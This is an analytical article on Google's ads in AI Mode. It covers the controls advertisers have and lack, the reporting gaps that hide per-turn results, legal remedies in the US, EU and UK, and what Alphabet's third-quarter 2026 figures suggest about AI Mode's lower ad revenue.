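Brand exclusions keep ads away from searches that mention chosen brands, and URL exclusions stop Google from sending people to chosen pages of the advertiser's site. Neither depends on whether the search took place in AI Mode. A URL exclusion may not stop the ad, since Google can link it to another page. *Make AI Max work for your business* (Ervin, 2026) announced experiments that test AI Max with brand and location controls switched on, which makes those controls easier to evaluate. Excluding the United States as a location would keep ads away from American users of AI Mode, but also from the rest of the American market.

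A retailer can also withdraw a product from its Shopping ads or describe it in less detail in the product feed. Withdrawing the product keeps its Shopping ads out of AI Mode but also removes them from ordinary search, and the product could still appear in AI Mode as an organic result. A less detailed description would match the product less well to detailed questions, and to many ordinary searches too. It could also make the ad worse, because Google's AI now uses the feed to write some ad text, as PPC Land notes.

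Advertisers can't set separate bids for AI Mode and ordinary search, so lowering a bid to avoid AI Mode also makes the ad less likely to win auctions in ordinary search. Google's Smart Bidding software may already bid less on questions that rarely lead to a sale. That would help the advertiser, but the software makes the decision and the advertiser can't easily check it.

### What a phone-case seller could do

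A small company might sell a $45.99 iPhone Duo case, like the one in Schwartz's second carousel, and want to appear when people search for "iphone duo case", but not under his follow-up, "i love iphones, does the duo need a case?" The product card would come from a Shopping campaign, and the company might also run text ads in a Search campaign.

| Change | Effect under the follow-up | Effect in ordinary search |
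| --- | --- | --- |
| Add "need" as a negative keyword in both campaigns | Probably blocks the ads here, but not under "is a case worth it?" | Blocks searches such as "what case do i need for iphone duo" |
| Use only exact match in the Search campaign | Probably blocks the text ad, but not the product card | Loses the wider searches that broad match would reach |
| Turn off AI Max in both campaigns | May change little, since the question names the phone and the product | Loses some searches worded in unexpected ways |
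| Exclude searches that mention Apple's brands, where the campaign allows it | Probably blocks the ads | Blocks most of the searches the company wants |
| Withdraw the case from Shopping ads | Blocks the product card | Removes the product card there too |
| Lower the bids | Makes the ads less likely to appear | Makes the ads less likely to appear |

A hypothetical example shows why the company would probably put up with AI Mode. Suppose it makes $20 on each case before advertising and pays 50 cents per click. In ordinary search, 4% of clicks lead to a sale, so each click brings in 80 cents on average and the company makes 30 cents. In AI Mode, only 1% do, so each click brings in 20 cents and the company loses 30 cents.

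If the company gets 900 clicks a month from ordinary search and 100 from AI Mode, it earns $270 on the ordinary search clicks and loses $30 on the AI Mode clicks, for a profit of $240. Turning off only the AI Mode ads, if Google allowed it, would save the company $30 a month. If it stopped advertising the case on Google, it would avoid the $30 loss but give up the $270. The ads as a whole stay profitable as long as AI Mode supplies less than half of the clicks.

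Lower bids could work better. If the price fell to 20 cents per click, the company would break even on AI Mode and earn 60 cents on each ordinary click. It would then need to keep at least 400 of its 900 ordinary clicks to be no worse off. If it could keep more than 450, it had been bidding too much for ordinary search even without AI Mode.

Ads in AI Mode might also convert better than ads in ordinary search, in which case an advertiser would have no reason to opt out. Advertisers can't calculate this from their own figures, because Google doesn't report AI Mode results separately.

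### One inventory or a separate switch

Google treats AI Mode as more space for existing campaigns, which is a sensible default. It helps sellers reach people whose questions they wouldn't have thought to bid on, like the one about the green pool, and they normally pay nothing for an impression without a click. Google also recommends Smart Bidding to keep ads in line with the advertiser's goals. If that works, a retailer has little reason to care which part of Search produced a sale.

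Google said in October that its research shows people are comfortable with ads in AI Mode and find them "highly relevant". The announcement gave no details of the research, so the claim is weak evidence.

An opt-out setting would also be hard to define, because an advertiser that opted out of AI Mode alone could still have an ad in the AI Overview where the conversation started.

Advertisers object that they are paying for a placement they didn't choose and can't assess. According to PPC Land, they can't isolate it, compare it with a benchmark or exclude it. Some companies may also dislike the placement even if it is profitable, because their ads appear with an answer that they can't see in advance and that may contain mistakes. Ads for four phone cases could also follow an answer that the phone doesn't need a case.

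Google has offered comparable choices before. It has long let advertisers exclude its search partners, which are other websites that show Google's search ads, from Search campaigns. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a switch for publishers that the company began testing in June 2026. The switch lets a website withdraw its links and content from AI Overviews and AI Mode but stay in ordinary search, where Google says it won't use the choice as a ranking signal. The agency Herdl says website owners in the United States have since reported seeing the switch.

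The publishers' switch shows that Google can let a company leave its AI features without leaving Search, and Google's auction already discards ads for many other reasons. A switch for ads might still not be simple to build. Google's arguments support including advertisers by default, but not preventing them from leaving once they have considered those arguments. A likely reason for not offering an opt-out is that Google would have fewer bidders in AI Mode, which would lower ad prices.

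Microsoft guarantees that exact match keywords take priority over every other type of campaign competing for the same placement, PPC Land reports. This gives advertisers more control than Google's nearest equivalent, which applies when the search is identical to the keyword. Microsoft's guarantee determines which campaign enters the auction, but it doesn't let advertisers opt out of AI answers.

### What advertisers got from US v. Google

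Judge Mehta made his findings on auction prices in *US v. Google* in his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text ads. He also found that Google had widened keyword matching while making it harder for advertisers to opt out, and had given them less data on the searches that triggered their ads. In his view, Google could do this because it faced too little competition.

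The Justice Department and the states that had joined the case asked the court to reverse both changes by requiring Google to offer an exact match option limited to the exact words of the search and to give advertisers fuller data on searches. Mehta refused both requests in his remedies decision of 2 September 2025, but he ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions. These disclosures may help advertisers understand a rise in prices, but they do not let advertisers control where their ads appear.

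The exact match option would have come close to letting advertisers opt their text ads out of follow-up answers. A company that bid only on "iphone duo case" would never have had a text ad under "does the duo need a case?" Its ad could still have appeared if someone typed "iphone duo case" into AI Mode.

It wouldn't have helped with the carousels that Schwartz saw. The monopoly ruling covered text ads, and Mehta found that Google lacked monopoly power in the wider market for search advertising, which includes shopping ads.

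Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February. Only the government's appeal could help advertisers, since Google is trying to overturn the ruling against it. Even a complete victory for the government wouldn't let advertisers opt out of AI Mode, because the government never asked for that.

### European and British rules

None of the eleven countries where AI Mode had ads at the start of November is in the European Union. If Google launches them there, the EU's Digital Markets Act will give advertisers more information than US law does. The Act requires Google to tell advertisers what they pay for their ads and to give them the tools and data to check how the ads perform, but it doesn't expressly let them refuse one placement within a search engine.

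The United Kingdom is the more immediate case because a launch is already planned there. In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, including AI Mode. This status lets the regulator write rules of conduct specifically for Google, and its work on such rules led to the switch for publishers. That switch covers a website's links and content but not its ads, so British advertisers would need a new rule to get their own switch.

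## What Google reports to advertisers and what it leaves out

Advertisers can't see which of their clicks came from AI Mode, or which followed a follow-up question. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop* noted that AI Mode clicks couldn't be identified when the tests began in May 2025. According to Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads*, Google's Ginny Marvin confirmed this a year later and said Google was still evaluating what the reports should look like. On 22 November 2026, Rijo wrote that Google still didn't break down its reports by conversation turn.

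In October and November, Google added more detail to its ad reports about how it matched ads to searches, but not about where the ads appeared.

### What advertisers can see

| Report | What it contains | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search terms | Searches that led to ads, or Google's approximation of them | Whether the search took place in AI Mode, and any earlier turns |
| Top-of-page figures | How often ads appeared in prominent positions | Any split between AI Mode, AI Overviews and ordinary results |
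| Performance Max channels | Results for Search, YouTube and other channels | AI Mode as a channel of its own |
| AI Max | The search term, headline and landing page for each match | The placement and the turn |

Google counts ads inside AI Overviews as "Top Ads", and Marvin said it also reports ads in AI Mode alongside other top-of-page ads. She said this before Google launched ads in follow-up answers, but if the rule still applies, a carousel at the bottom of the fourth answer in a conversation counts as a top-of-page ad. An advertiser whose top-of-page impressions are rising can't tell whether its ads are getting better positions or just appearing in more conversations.

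Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads PMax Segmentation In Asset Reporting & Channel Reporting Features* (2025) describes improvements to Performance Max channel reports and a new way to split results for each text or image by device, time, conversions and network. But AI Mode is part of Search, and PPC Land found no setting that separates it from the rest of a Search, Shopping or Performance Max campaign.

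AI Max has the most detailed reports. Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns* lists separate reports for search terms, keywords, ad material and landing pages. Google also gives developers a view that pairs each search term with the headline and landing page its software chose. Advertisers can break that view down only by date.

In October Google added four columns to the search terms report, showing the source of the match, the landing page, the headline and the description for AI Max traffic (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads search terms report adds 4 source columns*). In November it added a code to the web address behind an ad so that the advertiser's own analytics can identify clicks that came through AI Max. According to *Google's new parameter shows when an 'exact' click was really AI Max* (Rijo, 2026), the code identifies these clicks even when the ad was attached to an exact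 match keyword, though Google's own pages gave conflicting instructions for using it.

That code doesn't reliably identify clicks from AI Mode. AI Max also matches ads to ordinary searches, and a campaign can reach AI Mode through broad match without using AI Max. A shop that counted its AI Max clicks as AI Mode clicks would include many from ordinary searches and miss some that came through broad match.

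### What website owners can see

Google gives website owners some of the figures it doesn't give advertisers. In June 2026 it began using Search Console, its free reporting tool for site owners, to show some sites how often they appeared in its generative features, including AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). On 1 December, Southern reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (2026) that the tool now included clicks and click-through rates from those features, with more figures to come.

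A retailer can therefore find out how often people click on its unpaid links in Google's AI features, but not how often they click on the ads it pays for there. The two reporting systems are separate, so adding the same breakdown to the ad reports may take some work. Google probably has the data, though, because it has to know where an ad will appear to show it, and whether a question is a follow-up to offer its multiturn ads product.

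Google says its ad reports focus on "what will be most actionable". Advertisers do have fewer uses for separate AI Mode figures, because Google doesn't let them opt out of AI Mode or set a separate bid there. But a retailer could still respond to poor results by rewriting its product feed or moving part of its budget to another company.

### Why search terms don't identify follow-ups

Advertisers don't seem able to pick out AI Mode searches by their length, even though people write longer questions in AI Mode than in ordinary search. Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, analysed more than 400 advertising accounts and found no clear shift towards longer reported queries.

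One likely reason is that Google may replace the words typed in AI Mode with what a help page quoted by PPC Land calls its "best approximation of the user's intent". Google might report "i love iphones, does the duo need a case?" as "iphone duo case", which would look exactly like an ordinary search.

Google also leaves rare search terms out of the report, and long follow-ups are likely to be rare. Marvin said Google raised the threshold for showing a term solely to protect privacy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Defends Hidden Search Terms As Solely Privacy Driven* (2025). She was responding to Collin Slattery, an advertiser who had analysed 14 million clicks in 933 campaigns. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads hidden search terms cost advertisers* reports his conclusion that up to 85 cents of each dollar spent on hidden terms is wasted. That figure may overstate the harm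 from hiding terms, since unusual searches might convert badly even if advertisers could see them. The court in *US v. Google* declined to order Google to provide fuller data on searches.

Third, AI Mode may still account for too few ads to change the averages much. Suppose an ordinary search has four words and an AI Mode question has twelve. If AI Mode supplied 5% of the terms in a report, the average would rise only from 4 words to 4.4. Kerhoas's result fits any of these explanations, so it isn't evidence that ads in AI Mode are rare.

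### How a good average can hide a loss

This example uses invented numbers. A shop makes $30 on each sale before advertising, so it sets a target of at most $30 in ad costs per sale. Its ads under first answers bring 1,000 clicks at $1 each and 50 sales. Its ads at later turns bring 200 clicks at the same price and 2 sales.

| | Clicks | Cost | Sales | Cost per sale | Profit after ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
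| First answers | 1,000 | $1,000 | 50 | $20 | $500 |
| Later turns | 200 | $200 | 2 | $100 | −$140 |
| Total in the report | 1,200 | $1,200 | 52 | $23.08 | $360 |

Google reports only the bottom row, where the campaign comfortably meets its target at $23.08 per sale. The shop therefore has no reason to look for a problem, even though it is losing $140 at later turns.

Ads at later turns could equally be the better ones. In a second version of the example, ads under first answers bring 32 sales and ads at later turns bring 20.

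| | Clicks | Cost | Sales | Cost per sale | Profit after ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | 1,000 | $1,000 | 32 | $31.25 | −$40 |
| Later turns | 200 | $200 | 20 | $10 | $400 |
| Total in the report | 1,200 | $1,200 | 52 | $23.08 | $360 |

The bottom row is the same to the cent, but the shop should now want more ads at later turns, not fewer.

Either version is plausible. Someone who has narrowed a list of laptops to those under $1,000 may be about to buy one, while someone who asks whether an espresso machine is hard to clean may already own it. The mix of the two probably differs between products, so a seller of coffee machines couldn't learn much from a finding about phone cases.

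Per-turn reporting would help, but the shop still couldn't be sure that its later turns missed the target. Two sales from 200 clicks is such a small sample that the 95% confidence interval for the true cost per sale runs from about $28 to more than $800. The shop would need to collect figures for longer or combine several products.

Assigning credit for a sale is also difficult. A person might see an ad for a phone case at turn 1, ask two questions about the case and click on the ad at turn 3. If a report credited turn 3 with the sale, the first ad would look useless. Osmundson warned more broadly in May that advertisers may find it harder to understand which prompts or interactions influenced their results.

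Slow purchases could also make exploratory conversations look less valuable to advertisers than they are. Google is testing a metric called Qualified Future Conversions, which estimates sales up to 180 days after someone interacts with an ad. It might count a sale to someone who researches a sofa in November and buys it in March. However, the metric is Google's own estimate, and Google has announced nothing to suggest that it will report AI Mode separately from the rest of Search.

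### Whether automated bidding corrects for this

Smart Bidding could solve much of the problem without a new report, because it sets a separate bid for each search. If an advertiser will pay at most $30 per sale, a click is worth $30 times the chance that it leads to a sale. In the first version of the example, 5% of clicks under a first answer lead to a sale, so each click is worth $1.50. At a later turn, 1% do, so each is worth 30 cents. If Smart Bidding could distinguish these clicks, it would bid less at later turns and more under first answers.

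Software that couldn't distinguish clicks on ads in first answers from clicks on ads in later turns would value them all the same. About 4.3% of all clicks lead to a sale, so it would use the average value of $1.30 per click. That is too little for a click in a first answer and more than four times what a click in a later turn is worth.

Google hasn't said whether Smart Bidding takes the turn into account. PPC Land lists location, device, time of day and past conversion patterns as signals for ads in AI Overviews. The software may use others, and the wording of a follow-up could be a useful signal even if the turn number isn't. Google can also learn from thousands of advertisers at once, which gives it much more data than one shop's two sales. I expect it to correct for large, consistent differences between turns eventually, but multiturn ads had been running for less than six weeks by early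 December.

A target can also allow the loss to continue, since it normally applies to the average cost of a sale and not to each sale. In the example, the first-answer ads bring 50 sales for $1,000, or $20 each. Software set to get as many sales as possible at an average of $30 could add seven more at $100 each, for a total of 57 sales at an average of $29.82. This would meet the target, but the shop would lose $70 on each of the seven added sales. The shop could avoid this by setting a lower target, though it would probably lose some profitable sales too.

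### Google's claim about click-through rates

Google has made only one claim about how these ads perform, and has given no figures to support it. In its October announcement, it described the click-through rates of sponsored and organic products in AI Mode as "already similar". Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, repeated the claim to investors, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*.

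The claim compares paid product cards with unpaid ones. If it is true, people aren't avoiding the paid cards. They might click on both equally because the ads are just as useful or because they haven't noticed which cards are ads, and the claim fits either explanation.

Google's claim of "similar" click rates doesn't cover text ads. Schwartz hoped the rates would be similar for products, since their cards are so visual, but asked about the text links. Google also hasn't said how close "similar" is, which weeks it measured or what it counts as a click. That definition matters because AI Mode has panels with details of a product and the stores that sell it, and opening one is worth less to a retailer than a visit to its site.

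Google also did not say whether it compared sponsored and organic cards that appeared with the same questions, which matters because Google tries to show ads where people are ready to buy. Suppose that on shopping questions people click on 4% of organic cards and 3% of sponsored ones, and that on research questions the rates are 1% and 0.8%. The ads do worse on both kinds of question, but if 90% of the ads and only 60% of the organic cards appear with shopping questions, both types of card average about 2.8%.

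Two rates can also be similar because both are low. PPC Land reported that the agency Seer Interactive found click-through rates on informational queries in ordinary search had fallen since mid-2024 by 61% for organic results and 68% for ads. Those figures don't apply directly to AI Mode, but they show why comparing ads with organic results is a poor substitute for giving the rate itself. Google's claim also doesn't show whether users find the extra advertising useful, as Sood observed.

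Google made the claim on the day it announced multiturn ads, so the claim doesn't cover how results vary by turn. Even an updated version could hide a steep drop in the click rate at later turns. If people clicked on 3% of ads under first answers and 0.5% of ads under later ones, and later answers carried 5% of all ads, the overall click rate would fall only to about 2.9%.

Alphabet's company-wide figures don't show how ads in AI Mode perform, because they cover far more than AI Mode. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and the cost per click rose 4%.

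### What advertisers can measure for themselves

The most reliable way available to measure the effect of ads is an experiment by region. The advertiser changes something in half of its regions, such as the budget or whether AI Max is on, and compares total sales with those in the other half. The advertiser then doesn't have to decide which click led to a sale. Google has made such tests easier. *Google Ads Launches New Search and AI Max Experimentation Tools* (Osmundson, 2026) lists tools for testing budgets, return targets, brand controls and location settings.

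None of these tools lets an advertiser turn off ads in AI Mode separately, so a regional test can show whether search ads or AI Max pay off overall, but not whether ads in AI Mode do. The effect may also be too small to detect. In the first version of the example, later turns supply 2 of the 52 sales, or about 4%. Even if the shop could turn off only the ads in those turns, it would need more than 10,000 sales in each half of the country to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible for a large retailer but not for this shop.

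An advertiser can also put broad match or AI Max in a campaign with its own small budget and judge that campaign separately. Jarboe (2026), in *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel*, recommends four account changes to test the new ad space and whether it is profitable. A separate budget limits the possible loss, but the campaign will still pick up many ordinary searches. The campaign used for comparison may also get some AI Mode clicks, because Google has let exact and phrase match into AI Mode.

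The launch of ads in a new country offers a cleaner comparison. A retailer that sells in Britain could compare its cost per sale before and after ads arrive in AI Mode there. If Google keeps to its schedule, the launch will fall in the last weeks of 2026, when Christmas shopping will also affect the figures. The retailer would therefore need to compare Britain with a similar country where ads had not launched. The result would cover ads in AI Mode generally, not multiturn ads, which are still limited to the United States.

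Manual sampling, in which someone at the advertiser tries a fixed set of conversations in AI Mode, is the only one of these methods that can show which turn an ad appeared in. It is also a good way to see what customers see, including a badly matched ad or a cheaper rival in the next card. It can't measure clicks or sales, and it may not reproduce what a signed-in customer would see.

A company sampling AI Mode for its own ads also has to ask a lot of questions. In November 2025, more than a year after Google launched ads inside AI Overviews, the software company Adthena found 13 of those ads in 25,000 results pages, PPC Land reported. At that rate, someone who checked 1,000 pages would more likely than not have found none. Ads in AI Mode are now much more common. The research firm Similarweb found them on nearly 30% of the AI Mode queries that were eligible for ads in August 2026. But any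 one company's ads are rarer. If a company's ads appeared in one in fifty of the answers with ads, it would see them about six times in 1,000 eligible questions, spread over every turn it tested.

Buying data from firms like Similarweb saves the labour of collecting it. PPC Land warns that these firms' measurements of AI Mode conflict sharply, and there is no public ad library to check them against. The firms can estimate how often ads appear, but they can't see what a retailer paid for a click or whether the person who clicked bought anything.

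### How ChatGPT and Copilot compare

OpenAI's advertisers avoid part of this problem because ads in ChatGPT aren't an extension of a search campaign. Their costs and clicks therefore aren't combined with those from ordinary search. A retailer that buys ads in both places can work out a cost per sale for ChatGPT but not for AI Mode.

OpenAI also has a tracking pixel, a piece of code on an advertiser's site that connects ads to what people do afterwards. PPC Land reported that in August 2026 OpenAI gave advertisers ten days to opt out of a feature that does more of this matching automatically. Search Engine Land reported that in early November OpenAI was testing tools that let businesses track their performance within ChatGPT.

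None of this is broken down by conversation turn, so a retailer with a cost of $23.08 per sale in ChatGPT could have the same hidden loss or success as the shop in the example.

Microsoft's position is more like Google's, since it sells ads in both an ordinary search engine and a chatbot. It can measure Copilot separately, as the *AdsWorldEngine* experiment did, but those results were internal and don't show how much of this data Microsoft shares with advertisers.

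## Why Google wants more ads in AI Mode

Google earns less from a question in AI Mode than from an ordinary search, and people are asking AI Mode more and more questions. Google's Philipp Schindler told investors this on 28 October 2026, the day Google announced multiturn ads. Putting ads in more answers is the most direct way to narrow the gap in earnings, but analysts disagree about whether more ads can close it.

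### Alphabet's third quarter

Alphabet's "Search & other" revenue, which is mostly search ads, rose 12% from a year earlier to $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai told investors that it had grown 19% in the first quarter, and in July he said it had grown 17% in the second. The slowdown matters because search brings in about half of Alphabet's revenue. If search revenue had grown 17% again, Alphabet would have taken in about $2.8 billion more in the quarter.

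Yet Pichai said the number of queries was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years, though he did not give the rate.

Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, lists the four causes that Schindler gave for the slowdown since the second quarter:

- Exchange rates moved against Google. Schindler called this the largest single cause.
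- Some retailers in Asia and the Pacific cut their advertising after the European Union ended an exemption for low-value imports.
- Media and entertainment companies went back to normal spending after the football World Cup.
- AI Mode queries grew strongly, which held revenue back "because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode".

Monetization here means how much ad revenue Google gets from a query. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, said that search revenue growth had begun to speed up in the third quarter of 2025, which makes comparisons with the year before harder for a few quarters.

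Exchange rates may be the largest of several causes of the slowdown in Search growth, but Forrester estimates that they explain only one or two of the five percentage points lost. The estimate is rough because Alphabet publishes currency-adjusted growth for the whole company but not for Search. Forrester also runs a business that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, and discloses this interest.

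On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% to $283.82, their worst day since the company went public in 2004, Rijo reports. AI Mode was only part of the reason. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) points to the cost of AI. Alphabet spent about $9 billion more on equipment in the quarter than its operations brought in. Total revenue was also slightly below analysts' expectations, and YouTube's ad revenue disappointed some of them, according to Huamani's *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026).

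Weak revenue from AI Mode is a much more plausible motive for multiturn ads than the fall in Alphabet's shares, which can't have prompted the ads because Google had announced them the day before. Google would have seen the weak revenue in its own figures long before investors did. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, describes the new ads as part of Google's effort to earn more from AI search.

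### Did people click less?

Search revenue from clicks is the product of four numbers:

revenue = queries × ads per query × click-through rate × cost per click

If 1,000 queries show two ads each, people click on 2% of the ads, and advertisers pay $1.50 per click, Google earns $60 from 40 clicks.

Alphabet doesn't publish the first three numbers, but it does publish the growth of their product, which it calls paid clicks, and of the fourth number, cost per click. Rijo reported that in Alphabet's quarterly filing, paid clicks were up 8% and cost per click was up 4%. Multiplying 1.08 by 1.04 gives growth of about 12%, the same as the growth in Search revenue. The figures match because Alphabet calculates cost per click by dividing its revenue from clicks by the number of clicks.

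According to the filing, paid clicks rose 11% in the first nine months of 2026, and the cost per click again rose 4%. Since clicks rose only 8% in the third quarter, they must have grown by about 12.5% in the first half of the year. Most of the slowdown therefore came from clicks, while prices kept rising at about the same pace.

That limits how much exchange rates can explain. A stronger dollar makes a click in Japan or Germany worth fewer dollars, but it doesn't change how many people click. Allowing for rounding, growth in the cost per click has slowed by at most about 1.5 points since the first half. Exchange rates could have had a larger effect only if something else was also pushing prices up. The departure of Asian retailers may have done so if they were buying cheap clicks, since losing those clicks raises the average price. Unless something like that happened, the filing supports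 Forrester's estimate.

Whether people clicked on fewer ads per query depends on the number that Pichai left out.

| If queries grew by | Clicks per query | Revenue per query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Up 3% | Up 7% |
| 10% | Down 2% | Up 2% |
| 15% | Down 6% | Down 3% |
| 20% | Down 10% | Down 7% |

Clicks per query fell if queries grew by more than 8%, and revenue per query fell if they grew by more than 12%. A five-year high could be in any of these rows. Schindler's remark makes the lower rows more likely but doesn't rule out the others.

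Another problem is that Alphabet's count of paid clicks includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store. If 80% of paid clicks came from Search and grew 5%, while the other 20% grew 20%, the total would grow 8%. Clicks per search could therefore have fallen more than the table suggests, or less if Search clicks grew faster than the others.

Clicks per query also depend on what Google counts as a query. If every follow-up counts, a person who used to search once for a phone and now asks AI Mode four questions makes four times as many queries while still shopping for one phone. Clicks per query would then fall even if the person clicked on as many ads as before.

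### Extra questions or replacements?

Google loses money on a question in AI Mode only when the question replaces a search that would have earned more. If the person would not have searched otherwise, even a small amount of revenue is a gain.

Suppose Google handled 1,000 ordinary searches last year and earned 5 cents on each, for $50. This year it handles 1,200 queries, 20% more, and earns 5 cents on each ordinary search and 2 cents on each question in AI Mode. If people still make all 1,000 ordinary searches and the other 200 queries are extra questions in AI Mode, revenue rises 8% to $54. If people move 100 of their searches to AI Mode and also ask 200 extra questions there, revenue rises only 2% to $51.

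Schindler's comment that AI Mode had an impact on the slowdown suggests that people asked at least some of their AI Mode questions instead of making ordinary searches. But he might have meant only that revenue hadn't kept up with queries. Google hasn't published how many ordinary searches people stop making once they start using AI Mode, a figure that would clear this up.

### Which numbers multiturn ads change

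Multiturn ads raise the number of ads per query, because answers that used to have no ads can now have some. But people may click less often on ads beside questions that aren't really about shopping, and advertisers may bid less for those clicks. The number of queries could also fall if ads make people end their conversations sooner.

This table covers 1,000 invented conversations of three questions each. At first, Google shows two ads with every opening answer and none with follow-up answers. It then adds two ads to half of the follow-up answers. People click on 1% of these ads, compared with 2% of the ads in opening answers, and advertisers pay 90 cents per click instead of $1.

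| | Ads with opening answers only | Ads with half the follow-ups too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Ads per query | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Click-through rate | 2% | 1.5% |
| Cost per click | $1.00 | $0.97 |
| Revenue | $40 | $58 |

Google earns 45% more even though its ads have a lower click-through rate and a lower price on average. A drop in either measure in AI Mode would therefore not show that multiturn ads had failed.

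The gain is smaller if the later ads take clicks from the earlier ones. If half of the 20 people who click on a later ad would otherwise have clicked on one under the opening answer, total clicks rise from 40 to 50 instead of 60, and revenue rises to only $48. This overlap seems likely when the second question is a narrower version of the first, as with laptops and then laptops under $1,000. It's less likely when the second question is about something new, such as a case for the phone.

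### Why AI Overviews didn't cause the same problem

In 2025 Google told investors that AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as ordinary search. AI Mode and AI Overviews give Google very different amounts of room for ads, though some investors may have expected AI Mode to earn at that rate too.

The results page around an AI Overview still has room for text and product ads, so Google had little need to sell ads inside the summary to keep its revenue up. Adthena found very few ads inside AI Overviews in November 2025, which suggests that the ads around them brought in nearly all the ad revenue from those pages. AI Mode has no such page around its answers, so Google has to find new places for ads or do without them.

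Google's 2025 statement was about adding a summary to a page that already made money, and its 2026 statement is about replacing that page, so the two are compatible. But the 2025 statement is less reassuring now that Google has joined AI Overviews to AI Mode. Someone who reads an AI Overview and types a follow-up starts on a page with the usual ads and continues in AI Mode, where follow-up answers apparently had no ads until recently. Even if the AI Overview earned as much as ever, the follow-up answers would lower the average revenue per answer.

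### The case for a temporary gap

Zhao (赵) reports in *谷歌的“大麻烦”*, a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, that Pichai compared AI Mode with Google's move to mobile phones more than a decade ago, when it concentrated on making search work well and the revenue followed. According to the same article, Schindler told analysts that experiments with ads had produced encouraging results and that Google was extending ads in AI Mode and AI Overviews to more queries.

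At least part of the gap is almost certainly temporary, because Google had barely started selling ads in AI Mode. This is a better argument than the one from mobile phones. Throughout the third quarter, Google showed the ads only in the United States and still described them as a test, while people in most of the world could use the product. Questions from India or Brazil presumably earned nothing, which would have lowered the worldwide average even if American questions had earned as much as ordinary searches.

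*Alphabet* (Librarian Capital, 2026), an investor's newsletter, is more optimistic still. It argues, correctly, that AI searches make money. It also argues that other factors slowed revenue in the third quarter, but Schindler himself named AI Mode as one of the causes.

The comparison with mobile phones is imperfect because a phone search still produced a list of links, with ads at the top that people saw first. In AI Mode, people often see a complete answer first, so an ad at the end has to offer something the answer didn't. Google has begun moving ads into the answer, but ads there are the hardest to tell apart from its own recommendations.

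### The case for a lasting gap

Forrester argues that AI Mode is the only one of Schindler's causes that grows every quarter. The World Cup is over, advertisers will adjust to the import rules, and exchange rates can reverse, but Google is encouraging people to use AI Mode.

This is right about the direction, but it doesn't separate slower revenue growth from lower revenue per query. Suppose a question in AI Mode earns 40% as much as an ordinary search, and AI Mode's share of all queries rises from 10% to 20% in a year. Average revenue per query falls by about 6%, which substantially reduces that year's growth. If the share then stays at 20%, it no longer slows growth, but revenue per query remains 12% lower than it would be if both earned the same. The slowdown could therefore end while AI Mode still earns less per query, and investors who watch only the growth rate might not notice the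 difference.

Forrester's argument shows that the gap matters more as AI Mode grows, but it doesn't show that the gap will last. It will last only if something keeps a conversation from earning as much as the searches it replaces. The most plausible reason is that a conversation has fewer moments when someone is open to an ad. A person buying an espresso machine might once have searched for the best models, then for a comparison of two of them and then for the lowest price, and seen ads each time. AI Mode can handle all three in one answer, which would help explain why questions there are so much longer than ordinary searches. Many of the follow-ups are then about details, such as how to clean the machine, and few companies will pay much to advertise alongside those answers.

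On the other hand, Google learns more about what a person wants from a long question. An ad for a narrow machine that froths milk and costs under $400 is worth more to the machine's seller if the person has just asked for one. Conversations can also create new chances to sell, as when Schwartz asked whether a phone needed a case. Fewer ads at higher prices could bring in as much money as before, but nobody outside Google has the figures to know whether they do.

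The investor Gene Munster warned that weak Search revenue could revive fears about chatbots taking Google's business, but only if no one-off causes explained the weakness. Schindler named several such causes. Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, asked whether AI is now affecting more of the searches that make money. That would be a more serious problem than many extra questions about history homework, which never earned Google much.

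### What would settle it

Revenue per query, the figure people usually argue about, is a poor measure of how AI Mode affects Google's revenue. Suppose buying an espresso machine used to take three searches that earned 5 cents each, and now takes five questions that earn 3 cents each. Revenue per query has fallen by 40%, but Google still makes 15 cents. It would be much more useful to compare what Google earns over several months from all the searches of similar people with and without AI Mode.

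Google could find out by hiding AI Mode from a random group of users and comparing ad revenue between the groups. It may have tried something similar. Rijo reports that on 30 October a user named Len Raleigh posted that the AI Mode button had vanished from one of his Chrome sessions. Schwartz couldn't reproduce it, and Google hasn't commented, so the only evidence is one screenshot. Google also put ads into AI Mode in ten more countries that same week, so a missing button wouldn't show that it is pulling back.

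Outsiders could learn a lot from the share of AI Mode answers with ads and the revenue per conversation in the United States, where the ads have run longest. Both should rise for a while on either view, because Google is adding ads. The two views differ on what happens once nearly every answer on a commercial topic has ads. If revenue per conversation has caught up with revenue from the searches it replaced, the gap was temporary. If it levels off well below that, conversations offer fewer chances to sell, and Google would have to charge more for each click or accept the loss.

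Alphabet's fourth-quarter results won't be enough to decide between them. According to Zhao, Schindler expects exchange rates to keep hurting Search, and Ashkenazi's warning about harder comparisons also applies. Multiturn ads will have run for only about nine weeks of that quarter, in one country. Alphabet already has its query growth figure, and if it published that beside its paid clicks, investors could at least fill in the right row of the table.
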